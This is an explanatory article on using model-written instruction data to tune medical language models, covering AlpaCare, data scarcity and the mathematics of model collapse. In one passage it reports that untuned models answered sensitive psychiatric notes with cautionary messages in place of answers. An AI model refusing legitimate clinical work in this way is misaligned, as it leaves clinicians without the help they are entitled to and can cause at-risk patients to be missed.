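# Synthetic Instruction Data and Model Collapse in Medical Language Models

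## Why medical models are trained on synthetic instructions, and what model collapse means

A medical language model is usually a general-purpose language model trained further on medical material. Part of that training uses worked examples, each pairing a question or task with a good answer. Medicine has few such examples that anyone may share, so developers now routinely have another language model write them. This carries a known risk of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose uncommon content first and general quality later. In medicine, the uncommon content includes rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

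*A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes three optional stages for turning a general model into a medical one. Continued pretraining trains the model on raw text such as textbooks and clinical notes. Instruction tuning trains it on instructions paired with good responses. The last stage uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same question with the better one marked. Developers have mostly used model-written text for instruction tuning.

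An instruction pair consists of an instruction and a response, and both can be very short. In *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025) give an example where the instruction asks whether metoprolol is a beta-blocker or an antiplatelet drug, and the response is "Beta-blocker". A general model probably has that fact already, so the pair mostly trains it to answer the question asked, briefly and in the right terms. Other examples in the tutorial have the model explain high blood pressure to a patient or extract the diagnoses from a record. A synthetic pair has the same form, but a model wrote the instruction, the response or both. Nazar and colleagues say that a visible gain usually requires at least a few thousand to tens of thousands of pairs, and at that scale clinicians' time is the first obstacle.

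### Why real pairs are scarce

*MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much clinician time instruction data takes. The team asked clinicians what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient's electronic record. Fifteen clinicians from seven specialties submitted 1,314 instructions, of which 983 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Writing the instructions was the quicker part, because the clinicians didn't have to open a record. For answering, Fleming and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing one patient's record for a specific question can take 30 minutes or more, before writing the answer. The team matched instructions to suitable records and ended up with clinician-written answers for 303 of them, based on 276 patients. At half an hour per patient, that is nearly 140 hours of reading. Ten thousand such pairs, each with its own record,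 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one clinician's full-time work. This rough estimate applies only to questions about records (the metoprolol question takes seconds). Even the answers the team collected were not meant as training data, because MedAlign is a benchmark for testing models.

Privacy law is the next obstacle. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law of 1996, lets a hospital disclose records without the law's restrictions once it has de-identified them. The hospital can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and every date element more precise than the year, or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The US health department, HHS, acknowledges that both methods leave some risk and that de-identification loses information. For instance, removing dates can hide the order of a patient's treatments within a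 year.

Contracts also restrict how researchers can use patient records. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing instruction data based on patient records comes from MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. Researchers must sign an agreement to get MIMIC from the repository PhysioNet. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the agreement prohibits sharing access with third parties, including by sending records through a company's programming interface. The notice strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. Anyone who wants to generate question-and-answer pairs from MIMIC notes with a cloud service, such as a commercial chatbot, must first verify that the service doesn't keep the data, train models on it or let employees read it.

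A team with lawful access to patient records may still be unable to release a model trained on them, because the model can leak the text it learned from. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, which used Spanish-language notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had marked 136 concepts, such as hopelessness and delusions, in 2,000 documents. To build a model they could release, the researchers used only the short marked phrases, which were already public and which they had checked for identifying details. They used Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, to write clinical-sounding sentences around the phrases, then tuned a second open model, Mistral-small, on 3,740 of those sentences.

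They scored models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed mentions against false alarms and gives every concept equal weight. Mistral-small scored 0.60 with no tuning, 0.79 after tuning on the synthetic sentences and 0.86 after tuning on the real notes. At a second hospital, on a slightly smaller set of concepts, the synthetic version scored 0.73 and the real-data version 0.81. That is a moderate drop in performance for a model anyone can download. However, Llama had added symptoms to its sentences that nobody had asked for, and the training data at first had no labels for them. Tuning on that version gave a score of only 0.49, worse than no tuning at all. Tuning on the synthetic sentences helped only after the team labeled the extra symptoms with an older rule-based system built from the real notes. The synthetic data therefore relied on expert work on real patients at two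 points.

In the same study, 27 of the 136 concepts appeared fewer than three times in either the training or the test notes, too seldom for the researchers to score. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, find the same problem in recorded consultations, where the carefully annotated collections hold between tens and a few hundred encounters, all from primary care. A generator model can write a hundred cases of a rare disease on request, and Apartsin and Aperstein count this control among the main attractions of synthetic text. I expect it to supply enough cases more reliably than it makes their content accurate, because the generator was itself trained on few real ones.

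The problem is worse in languages and specialties with little text. Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, set out to make clinical notes in European Portuguese. Their real sources were 281 European Portuguese cases, all from neurology, and 1,000 notes from Brazil. They tuned a small Llama model on both and generated 100,000 notes. The imbalance in the sources carried over, and a language classifier at first recognised only about a third of the generated notes as European Portuguese. Lopes and Félix then replaced Brazilian expressions, filtered out faulty notes, and kept 54,518.

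### Distillation, self-training and recursive training

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models, in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, the models lose information about the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases are. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

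Rare cases, which form the tail of the distribution, disappear first because a finite sample can miss them entirely. Suppose that one clinical note in 10,000 describes a certain disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 notes. The chance that none of them describes the disease is about 37 per cent, whereas a disease described in one note in ten would almost certainly appear. If the rare disease is missing, a second model trained only on these notes cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

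The loss becomes permanent because the chain continues, so the kind of synthetic training a developer uses matters. Distillation trains a student model on the output of a different, usually stronger, generator model. The Colombian project did this with Llama as the generator and Mistral-small as the student. The student can pick up the generator's gaps and mistakes, but its own mistakes do not affect the generator, which stays unchanged. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result about networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train only on synthetic data without collapsing, provided all the data comes from stable sources.

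In self-training, a model learns from its own output. For example, a developer might have it answer 5,000 questions, discard the bad answers and train it on the rest. A single round can make the model lose some rare content and become more confident in its errors, but the damage can't compound without later generations. Recursive training repeats this step, so each generation learns from the output of the one before. Only recursive training fits Shumailov and colleagues' definition of model collapse. Recursive training can also happen by accident, for instance when a hospital retrains a model on records that an earlier model helped write.

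Many researchers use the term more loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of them conflicting. One counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone. By that standard, the Colombian model would arguably have collapsed after a single round, although it matched or beat three of the models the same team had tuned on real notes. A definition that broad is of little use to someone deciding whether to build a synthetic dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish between a model's average error and its error on rare cases, which matters a good deal in medicine. The average can hold steady while the rare cases get worse, and a test made up of common complaints would not reveal it.

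Researchers often track these changes with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity on real text indicates that the model has learned better, but perplexity on synthetic text is harder to interpret. Lopes and Félix used a Portuguese language model to measure perplexity and got 68.32 for their synthetic notes and 82.57 for real Brazilian ones. They take the lower figure as a sign of quality. It could equally mean that the synthetic notes are more uniform, and the real notes did vary more in their number of sentences. Low perplexity also does not guarantee that the notes are medically correct. Of the 41 reasons that reviewers gave for judging a LusoClin note synthetic, seven were medical errors.

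### Forgetting and repetition

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while it trains on new material, is a different problem from model collapse, and text written entirely by people can cause it. Fleming and colleagues may have observed it when they compared several medically tuned versions of Llama 2 with the general chat model. The medical versions mostly scored worse on MedAlign's tasks. Whatever its exact cause, this drop is not model collapse, because it followed a single round of tuning. Fleming and colleagues point to tuning that favours short, exam-style questions, whereas 68 per cent of the clinicians' instructions asked for retrieval and summary from a long record.

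The boundary between forgetting and model collapse is less firm in theory. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting so broadly that it includes any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output. The definition is consistent, but it leaves out where the training text came from, which is what a dataset's builder can control.

Collapse occurs across a sequence of retrained models, so repetitive output from a single model is not collapse either. Lopes and Félix had to forbid their generator to repeat sentences or to use the word "patient" several times, but it was one fixed model whose behavior had not changed. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study that feeds a model its own output without retraining it. Repetition becomes relevant to collapse once someone trains the next model on the repetitive text.

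### Varied wording, coverage and safe behaviour

A dataset can avoid repetition and still leave out most of medicine. Coverage is the range of topics, patients, tasks and time periods in a dataset, and varied wording does not increase it. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that paraphrasing can only vary what the original examples already contain. For example, rewording the metoprolol question a thousand times would not add any information about a child with a fever.

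The Colombian study shows that seeking varied sentences does not ensure variety in clinical meaning. Frydman-Gani and colleagues set Llama's sampling to favour varied sentences and preferred diverse examples when choosing which to keep. But their prompts did not deliberately ask for symptoms that a patient denied, had years ago or described in a relative. These distinctions change a sentence's clinical meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving them out of the prompts may have made their model less robust.

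Instructions written by clinicians have gaps too. Internal medicine supplied 492 of the instructions that Fleming and colleagues collected, and primary care supplied three. Cui and colleagues checked which parts of the patients' histories the MedAlign instructions drew on and found that 55.3 per cent were in the last quarter of the timeline. Real data therefore does not guarantee broad coverage, and a model that generates instructions from a narrow set of real examples may well produce many more that are just as narrow.

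Coverage also matters for safety alignment, which trains a model to avoid harmful behaviour while remaining useful. Wang and colleagues say preference data should teach a medical model to be harmless and professional, and to answer as a doctor would in terms a patient can follow. A model that refuses everything gives no dangerous advice, but in medicine refusing can itself do harm. Frydman-Gani and colleagues found that untuned models occasionally responded to highly sensitive psychiatric notes with a cautionary message instead of an answer, which the researchers had to score as "symptom absent". In a search for patients at risk of suicide, that would mean missing a patient. A medical model's safety data therefore has to include distressing but legitimate requests that it should answer, as well as dangerous ones that it should decline.

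## AlpaCare: 52,000 medical instructions grown from a small clinician-written set

A clinician can write a few hundred good examples in a reasonable time, but not 50,000. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed how a language model could write the rest. AlpaCare, a model released a year later, applied this method to medicine. Both used models that are now long out of date, but the method still shapes how developers build medical instruction sets, and AlpaCare's results are often taken as evidence that varied instructions make a better medical model.

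### The Self-Instruct loop

The Self-Instruct team worked with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They and their labmates started a pool of tasks by writing 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. A program repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by GPT-3, and listed them in a prompt for GPT-3 to continue with new ones. For each new instruction, GPT-3 wrote a response and, if the task needed one, an input. Tasks that passed filters joined the pool for use in later prompts.

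For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the team had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an input to match. When it wrote the input first, its inputs tended to fit one label. For example, its inputs for a task about detecting grammatical errors were usually grammatical. The medical equivalent would be to specify a rare diagnosis and then ask for a case, since a model given no diagnosis will probably write cases of common ones.

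The main filter removed near-duplicates using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with that of the texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. A new instruction entered the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Simpler rules removed tasks that mentioned images or graphs, and examples whose output merely repeated the input.

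The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task but only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct. Training on this flawed material still raised GPT-3's score on a set of 119 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. Before tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop at the right point, so it could learn the form of an answer even from incorrect examples, but a medical model's answers must also be correct.

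This was one round of self-training, not recursive training. GPT-3's instructions went back into its own prompts, but the model didn't change until the dataset was finished.

### From 167 seeds to MedInstruct-52k

*AlpaCare* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaced the general seeds with 167 tasks from clinicians. Each task is labelled by topic (such as radiology or genetics), viewpoint (such as a nurse's or a medical student's), type (such as a summary or an exam question) and difficulty. Difficulty runs from 1, for a fact that a quick search would find, to 5, for intricate cases that may have vague symptoms and no obvious diagnosis. The labels are meant to ensure coverage, which Self-Instruct had left to whatever its seed writers thought of.

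One published seed task is a request for a brief summary of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. It is labeled by topic (epidemics), viewpoint (epidemiologist), type (text generation) and difficulty (3). A program puts it in a prompt with two other seeds, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, adds 12 new tasks to the list. The prompt includes instructions to vary all four properties and to use simple first-person language for patients and professional terms for clinicians.

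Suppose GPT-4 writes this task (an invented example): "Write a brief summary about the 2014 Ebola epidemic, including the origins, spread, and interventions." If the task passes the filter, the program sends it to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) with a prompt to answer as a medical expert. The task and ChatGPT's summary form a pair, and Llama, the student model, is trained to produce that summary when given the task.

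Suppose a later run produces the same instruction with "2003 SARS outbreak" in place of "2014 Ebola epidemic". The two instructions share 12 of their 15 words in order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, so the filter discards the one on SARS. A third instruction, to explain to a worried parent how Ebola reached West Africa in 2014 and what stopped it, scores only about 0.2 against the first, so the filter keeps it. The dataset now has two instructions on Ebola and none of these on SARS. Because the filter compares only wording, coverage depends on the seeds, the prompt and GPT-4's medical knowledge.

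Zhang and colleagues stopped at 52,002 pairs to match the size of earlier general datasets, and called the result MedInstruct-52k. The dataset has about 311 pairs for every seed, so a gap in the seeds can affect many pairs. But every prompt drew its examples only from the clinicians' seeds, never from tasks GPT-4 had already generated, which should have limited drift.

The instructions cost about $900 and the responses about $500. Having GPT-4 write the responses too would have cost $15,000, so a weaker model wrote them, even though medical accuracy matters most there. One clinician checked 50 randomly chosen responses and judged 49 correct. Zhang and colleagues give no details of the one wrong answer. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, or some 5,000 wrong answers in the full set.

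Unlike Self-Instruct, this is distillation, with two stronger models as the generators.

### How well AlpaCare did

Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and compared the smaller one with five other tuned versions of Llama. One was Alpaca, which was trained on 52,002 general instruction pairs, also written by a model. The other four were medical models. ChatDoctor was trained on 100,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, MedAlpaca on about 230,000 questions and conversations, and Baize-Healthcare on about 100,000 online dialogues. PMC-LLaMA was trained on millions of papers and 30,000 textbooks before its instruction tuning.

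The medical tests were 1,000 patient questions from a collection called iCliniq and just over 200 new tasks from the project's clinicians. For each question, a judge model compared the tuned model's answer with a reference answer from each of four commercial models. It made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A win counted 1 and a tie 0.5, so a score of 50 out of 100 means the judge rated the two sets of answers equally. The table gives the average score across the four reference models.

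| Test | Judge | AlpaCare | Alpaca | Best other medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.6 | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Patient questions | Claude 2 | 38.8 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Clinicians' tasks | GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.5 | 23.2 | 35.5 |
| Clinicians' tasks | Claude 2 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 25.6 |

(For AlpaCare in the last row the paper prints 31.5, but the four scores behind it average 48.4.)

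On AlpacaFarm, a test of 805 general instructions, AlpaCare averaged 40.7 with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, compared with 22.7 for Alpaca and 25.8 for MedAlpaca. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied medical instructions also improve a model's general ability. AlpaCare still outperformed Alpaca when the base model was Llama 2 or Llama 3.

In a smaller human evaluation, three medical students compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter AlpaCare and PMC-LLaMA on 100 prompts, with the majority deciding each result. They preferred AlpaCare's answer for correctness in 54 per cent of cases. For helpfulness, they preferred AlpaCare's in 69 per cent and PMC-LLaMA's in 11 per cent. These preferences don't show how often either model was wrong or what mistakes it made. Zhang and colleagues warn that AlpaCare's rate of correct answers remains low and that it is likely to make up wrong ones.

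In one published example, AlpaCare, PMC-LLaMA and the untuned Llama all gave accurate information about metoprolol, but only AlpaCare used bullet points as instructed. Helpfulness here could mean following the requested format, which is useful but adds no medical knowledge.

### Did variety cause the gains?

The first reason to doubt AlpaCare's scores is the judge. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote AlpaCare's training responses, supplied one of the four sets of reference answers, and then scored the results. Against GPT-3.5-turbo's own answers, AlpaCare scored between 48 and 54 on the medical tests with every version of Llama, about what a good imitation of GPT-3.5-turbo would get. On the patient questions, the 7-billion-parameter AlpaCare scored 47.4 against GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, close to a draw with a far stronger model. It scored 26.9 when the judge was Claude 2, from the rival company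 Anthropic.

AlpaCare's lead on patient questions falls from 24 points to 12 when Claude 2 replaces GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. On general instructions, its lead over Alpaca falls from 19.7 points to 2.5. GPT-3.5-turbo scored AlpaCare at 34.2 and Alpaca at 14.5 against GPT-4's answers, while Claude 2 scored them at 18.8 and 16.3. The models also scored close together on two general tests with fixed answers, which depend less on a judge's preferences. AlpaCare scored 58.0 to Alpaca's 57.8 on StrategyQA, and 25.0 to 23.7 on DROP. These results give little support to the claim that training on varied medical instructions improves general ability.

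The medical gain is better supported. AlpaCare's lead on the clinicians' tasks grew when Claude 2 was the judge, and the human annotators also liked its answers. Some of that lead may reflect familiarity, because the project's clinicians wrote both the test and the seed tasks, using the same difficulty scale. Even so, AlpaCare was probably more useful than the other small medical models of 2023.

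It is unclear whether variety caused AlpaCare's gains, because no experiment in the paper changes the variety or size of the dataset while holding everything else fixed. Alpaca is the closest to a control because it used the same base model and the same number of pairs, but its data were general and its responses came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A better generator can produce gains without new instructions. In Self-Instruct, the tuned GPT-3 improved by 10 per cent when a stronger model rewrote the outputs for the same instructions. Self-Instruct also found that adding instructions beyond about 16,000 brought little improvement, so AlpaCare may not have needed all 52,000.

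The measure of variety is also weak. Zhang and colleagues paired the most common verbs in each dataset's instructions with their objects ("write" and "summary", say) and calculated how evenly the instructions were spread over the pairs. MedInstruct-52k scored 5.57 and the next best dataset 3.45. ChatDoctor's data scored zero because all 100,000 of its conversations use the same instruction to answer the patient, though the patients presumably asked about many conditions. A dataset can also score high and still have gaps, such as the lack of long inputs in AlpaCare's data. The prompt asked GPT-4 for inputs of 50 to 200 words, and AlpaCare was among the tuned models that mostly did worse than ordinary Llama 2 when Fleming and colleagues tested them on long patient records.

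In *DS²-INSTRUCT*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) ran a fairer test, giving every method the same generator, Qwen2.5-72B, and the same budget of 6,000 pairs per subject. One competitor was a version of Self-Instruct with human-written seeds from each subject. Their own method uses no seeds. The generator turns a description of the task into 50 keywords, then repeatedly adds more basic and more advanced concepts, along with terms from retrieved documents. It writes questions on single keywords and on pairs of keywords, at levels of thinking from recalling a fact to creating something new. For medical board exams, their method's instructions contained 6,834 different verb-object pairs, compared with 333 for Self-Instruct.

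This twentyfold difference in wording produced a modest improvement in the strongest student model. On MedQA, a test of board exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.4 per cent untuned, 48.9 after Self-Instruct and 51.0 after the keyword method. The last gap is about 26 questions out of 1,273, and some of it could be chance. Llama 3 gained more, rising from 27.4 to 31.6 with Self-Instruct and 39.2 with the keyword method. Its starting score was barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and an untuned Mistral model scored only 14 per cent. A score below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form, so part of the improvement in the weaker models probably came from learning the answer format.

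Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the keyword method also filters its answers. The generator answers each question five times, and a pair is kept only if at least three answers agree. With Mistral as the student, Xu and colleagues removed the keyword expansion, the levels of thinking and the answer filter one at a time, and scores fell in each case. Variety and verification therefore both seem to help. However, the filter may well remove more questions about rare diseases than about common ones, because a generator's answers will tend to be inconsistent on subjects it handles poorly. The filter will also keep any mistake that the generator makes consistently.

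### What replaced the 2023 recipe

Developers have since moved away from generating every instruction from a few seed examples. One alternative is the keyword method, and another is to start from existing documents. *FineMedLM-o1* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used 420,000 medical texts from the web. Qwen wrote two instructions for each text, scored them for quality, complexity and relevance to medicine, and checked for any that nobody could answer without seeing the text. This filtering kept 333,000 of roughly 840,000 instructions.

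For the simpler instructions, Qwen wrote two responses, and a separate model trained on human preferences picked the better one. A language model then checked whether the chosen response addressed the instruction and was grounded in the source text. Clinicians revised the responses that failed, but they never saw errors that the check missed. In AlpaCare, by contrast, clinicians wrote the seeds and one of them read 50 answers at the end.

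The pipeline yielded 300,000 pairs, nearly six times as many as AlpaCare had. Training on them raised Llama 3.1-8B's MedQA score from 55.3 to 57.7 per cent, before Yu and colleagues trained it further in step-by-step reasoning. This was another small gain, in a student model that already had far more medical knowledge than the first Llama.

MedInstruct-52k is still used to train medical models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote it, but *Learnware of Language Models* (2025), which used it to tune medical models, describes it as combining medical literature, clinical records and guidelines. Mistakes like this make recursive training harder to avoid, because a developer who mistakes synthetic text for clinical records may count it as the real data meant to prevent model collapse.

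## The Nature experiment on language models trained on their own text

The best-known evidence that training on model-written text can do lasting harm is a paper Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in July 2024. They built a chain of language models, each trained on text written by the previous one, and explained mathematically why rare content should vanish from such a chain. The mathematics is sound under clear assumptions, and it predicts that common content lasts a very long time. They found faster damage in their experiment, but they used a very small model and a method of generating text that favours predictable output.

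### The chain of models

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta that is less than a fiftieth the size of the smaller AlpaCare. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to make generation 0. To produce text for the next model, they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had generation 0 continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned generation 1 on this dataset, used generation 1 to write the next one, and repeated the process through generation 9. They ran the full sequence five times.

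In one version of the experiment, no model after generation 0 trained on real text, and training made five passes over the data. In the other, every generation's training data included a random tenth of the original data, and training made ten passes. Because the number of passes also differed, the gap between the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

Both versions used prompts from the real articles, so every generation still started from the original topics. A chain of models that generated its own prompts might well degrade faster.

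### Perplexity and the generated text

Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on Wikipedia test text from 115 to 34. In the runs without real text, perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points. (The paper's wording could also mean a rise from 20 to 28, but the published graph's scale runs from 35 to 60.) *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary of the paper by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives generation 9 a perplexity of 53 without real text and 37 with a tenth of it. Both are worse than 34 but far better than 115, so even without real text, the model kept most of the benefit of its first fine-tuning after nine generations.

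*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) re-analyzes the published curves and shows that perplexity jumped within one generation and then plateaued at the higher level. Most of the measured loss therefore came from a single round of self-training, which is odd for a process that is supposed to compound.

The generated text provides better evidence of a build-up. Shumailov and colleagues used generation 0 to measure the perplexity of each passage that later generations wrote. Over the generations, a growing share of passages were easy for generation 0 to predict. A long tail of passages with very high perplexity also appeared, which generation 0 would never have produced. The later models had both lost variety and picked up new errors.

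The paper illustrates this with a prompt about who designed English parish churches. Generation 0 stayed on the subject, although it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Generation 1 placed St Peter's Basilica in Rome or Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, generation 7 an invented newspaper interview, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. One example can't show how common such failures were, and generation 0's dating error shows how weak the model was before it was trained on generated text.

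Repetition like this could have caused the decline, so Shumailov and colleagues also ran the chain with a penalty on repeated text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty pushed each model towards less likely continuations, which the next model then learned from. A rule against repetition, like the one in LusoClin, would therefore not protect a chain of models.

### Three sources of error

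Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build on one another. The main one is statistical approximation error, in which some content is lost by chance because the dataset a model generates is finite.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true pattern, however much data it has. Suppose a disease mostly affects teenagers and people over 60. A model that allows only one peak in the age of onset will put the typical patient in middle age, where the disease is rare. By itself, this error distorts the data only in the first generation, because the next model can fit the single peak it is trained on.

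Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training algorithm may favour some solutions over others, or the objective may reward the wrong thing.

*The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), listed only two sources of error and held that without sampling error, collapse would not continue past the first generation. The Nature version gives less reason to expect large datasets to prevent collapse. Its supplement works through a case in which each generation fits the data under a penalty that favours simpler curves, and the fitted distribution becomes steadily simpler even with unlimited samples.

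None of the three errors quite covers how a model's probabilities are turned into text. In the theory, each generation writes by drawing at random from what it has learned, so a sentence with a probability of one in 1,000 turns up about once in 1,000 tries. The experiment instead used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Beam search leaves out unusual text by design, however large the dataset. This probably explains much of the sudden loss in the first generation, and the language-model runs therefore did not directly test the theory.

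### How a rare finding disappears

To illustrate the theory, suppose that one of a hospital's 1,000 records mentions a rare finding, and that a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new records. The chance that none of the new records mentions the finding is about 37 per cent (0.999^1000).

The finding may survive in more than one record. The number of copies in the new dataset closely follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, so there is a 37 per cent chance of no copies, 37 per cent of one, 18 per cent of two and 8 per cent of more than two. Each copy then has its own chance of being lost in later generations.

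Let q(t) be the probability that a finding which starts with one copy is gone by generation t. If the first new dataset has k copies, all k lines must die out over the next t generations, which has probability q(t)^k. Averaging this over the possible values of k gives

q(t+1) = exp(−(1 − q(t))), with q(0) = 0.

The first four values are about 37, 53, 63 and 69 per cent. Each generation adds less than the one before because a finding that has survived for a while usually has several copies.

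*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) has a theorem that generalizes this calculation to any starting number of copies. With ten copies instead of one, all ten lines have to die out, so the probability is q(t) to the power of ten.

| Generation | Chance of loss, one copy at the start | Chance of loss, ten copies at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | less than 0.01% |
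| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

How long a finding survives depends on the number of records that contain it, not the percentage. A finding in one of every 1,000 records is very likely to disappear from a chain of datasets with 1,000 records each, but it is safe for many generations if each dataset has 100,000 records and so about 100 copies. Suresh and colleagues show that the time to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data.

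Many medical findings appear in only a few records. If 50 different findings each appear in one of the 1,000 records, about 34 of them will be gone after four generations, although together they took up at most 5 per cent of the original records. Across many such chains, the average number of copies per finding stays at one, so the findings that remain must average about three copies each. A model at the end of the chain would have no examples of most of the rare findings in its training data and would treat the rest as about three times as common as they are.

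With no new data, the process stops only when every record is the same. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance that a particular item is the one left equals its original share, here one in 1,000.

### Where real models differ from the calculation

The calculation assumes that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, that datasets stay the same size, that nobody filters them, and that the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Real models violate the last assumption by producing some content more often than it appeared in the training data and other content less often.

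Prior knowledge slows the loss because a fine-tuned model starts from one already trained on a great deal of text, and it usually still gives some probability to things that its latest training data left out. A disease missing from one generation's records can therefore reappear in the next. A prompt that names the disease can also bring it back.

The way models write usually speeds up the loss. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions and was then trained on its own answers. The answers were generated with top-p sampling, a common setting that ignores the least likely words. Here it kept only the most likely words needed to reach 95 per cent of the total probability. At 73 per cent of steps, the top word alone reached that cut-off,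 so no other word could be chosen. By the last round, this was true of 90 per cent of steps.

The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible words, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the fall to training twice on each answer. When they trained once and sampled from all possible words, entropy stayed flat, though they tried this combination in only one run.

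That result fits a short proof in their paper that the expected gradient (the average push on a model's parameters) is zero when the model trains on exact random samples of its own output. Likewise, in the rare-finding calculation, the average number of copies never changes, and only chance removes the finding. Self-training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model narrower on average, but ordinary ways of sampling and training do make it narrower.

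### The Gaussian example

Chance also narrows the range of measurements in records. Suppose blood sodium in a group of patients follows a normal distribution with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 4. A simple model estimates the mean and variance from 100 patients and generates 100 new values. The next model does the same with those values, and so on.

With n values per generation, each new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor, χ²(n−1)/(n−1), where χ²(n−1) is a chi-squared variable with n−1 degrees of freedom. The factor averages 1, so no single step is biased towards a smaller variance. But the product of many such factors shrinks towards zero, because a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out. For instance, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original.

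With 100 values per generation, the typical variance falls by about 1 per cent each time. After 100 generations, the standard deviation is typically about 2.4 instead of 4. A dangerously low sodium of 128, which started three standard deviations below the mean, is now five below it. The probability of a value that low or lower has dropped from about one in 740 to about one in 3.5 million, even if the mean has stayed at 140. In practice the estimated mean also drifts, and different chains settle at different values.

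Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sample size, the variance approaches zero as the number of generations grows. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations this takes is roughly proportional to the number of samples. With 100,000 patients per generation, a large loss of variance would take something like 100,000 generations, and nobody is likely to run a chain that long. Sampling error is a realistic threat to rare findings, but a poor explanation for general decline within a few generations of training on a large dataset.

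The vanishing finding is an example of early collapse, and the variance approaching zero is an example of late collapse. Shumailov and colleagues saw late collapse most clearly in simple models trained from scratch. They refitted a model of two clusters of points to 1,000 samples at a time. It was badly wrong by generation 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. An image model trained on handwritten digits was producing blends of different digits by generation 20. In the 2023 preprint, they claimed only early signs of collapse for the fine-tuned language models.

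### What the experiment leaves open

Schaeffer, who led the survey of collapse definitions, objects in *Comments on Shumailov et al* that the experiment discards all or most of its data after each round and never lets the dataset grow. Developers of large models normally add new text to their existing data, and Schaeffer's own simulations avoided collapse when they kept all the earlier data. This is a strong objection to predictions that the internet will ruin future general models. It is weaker for a hospital that retrains a model only on its most recent notes, because that is much closer to what Shumailov and colleagues tested.

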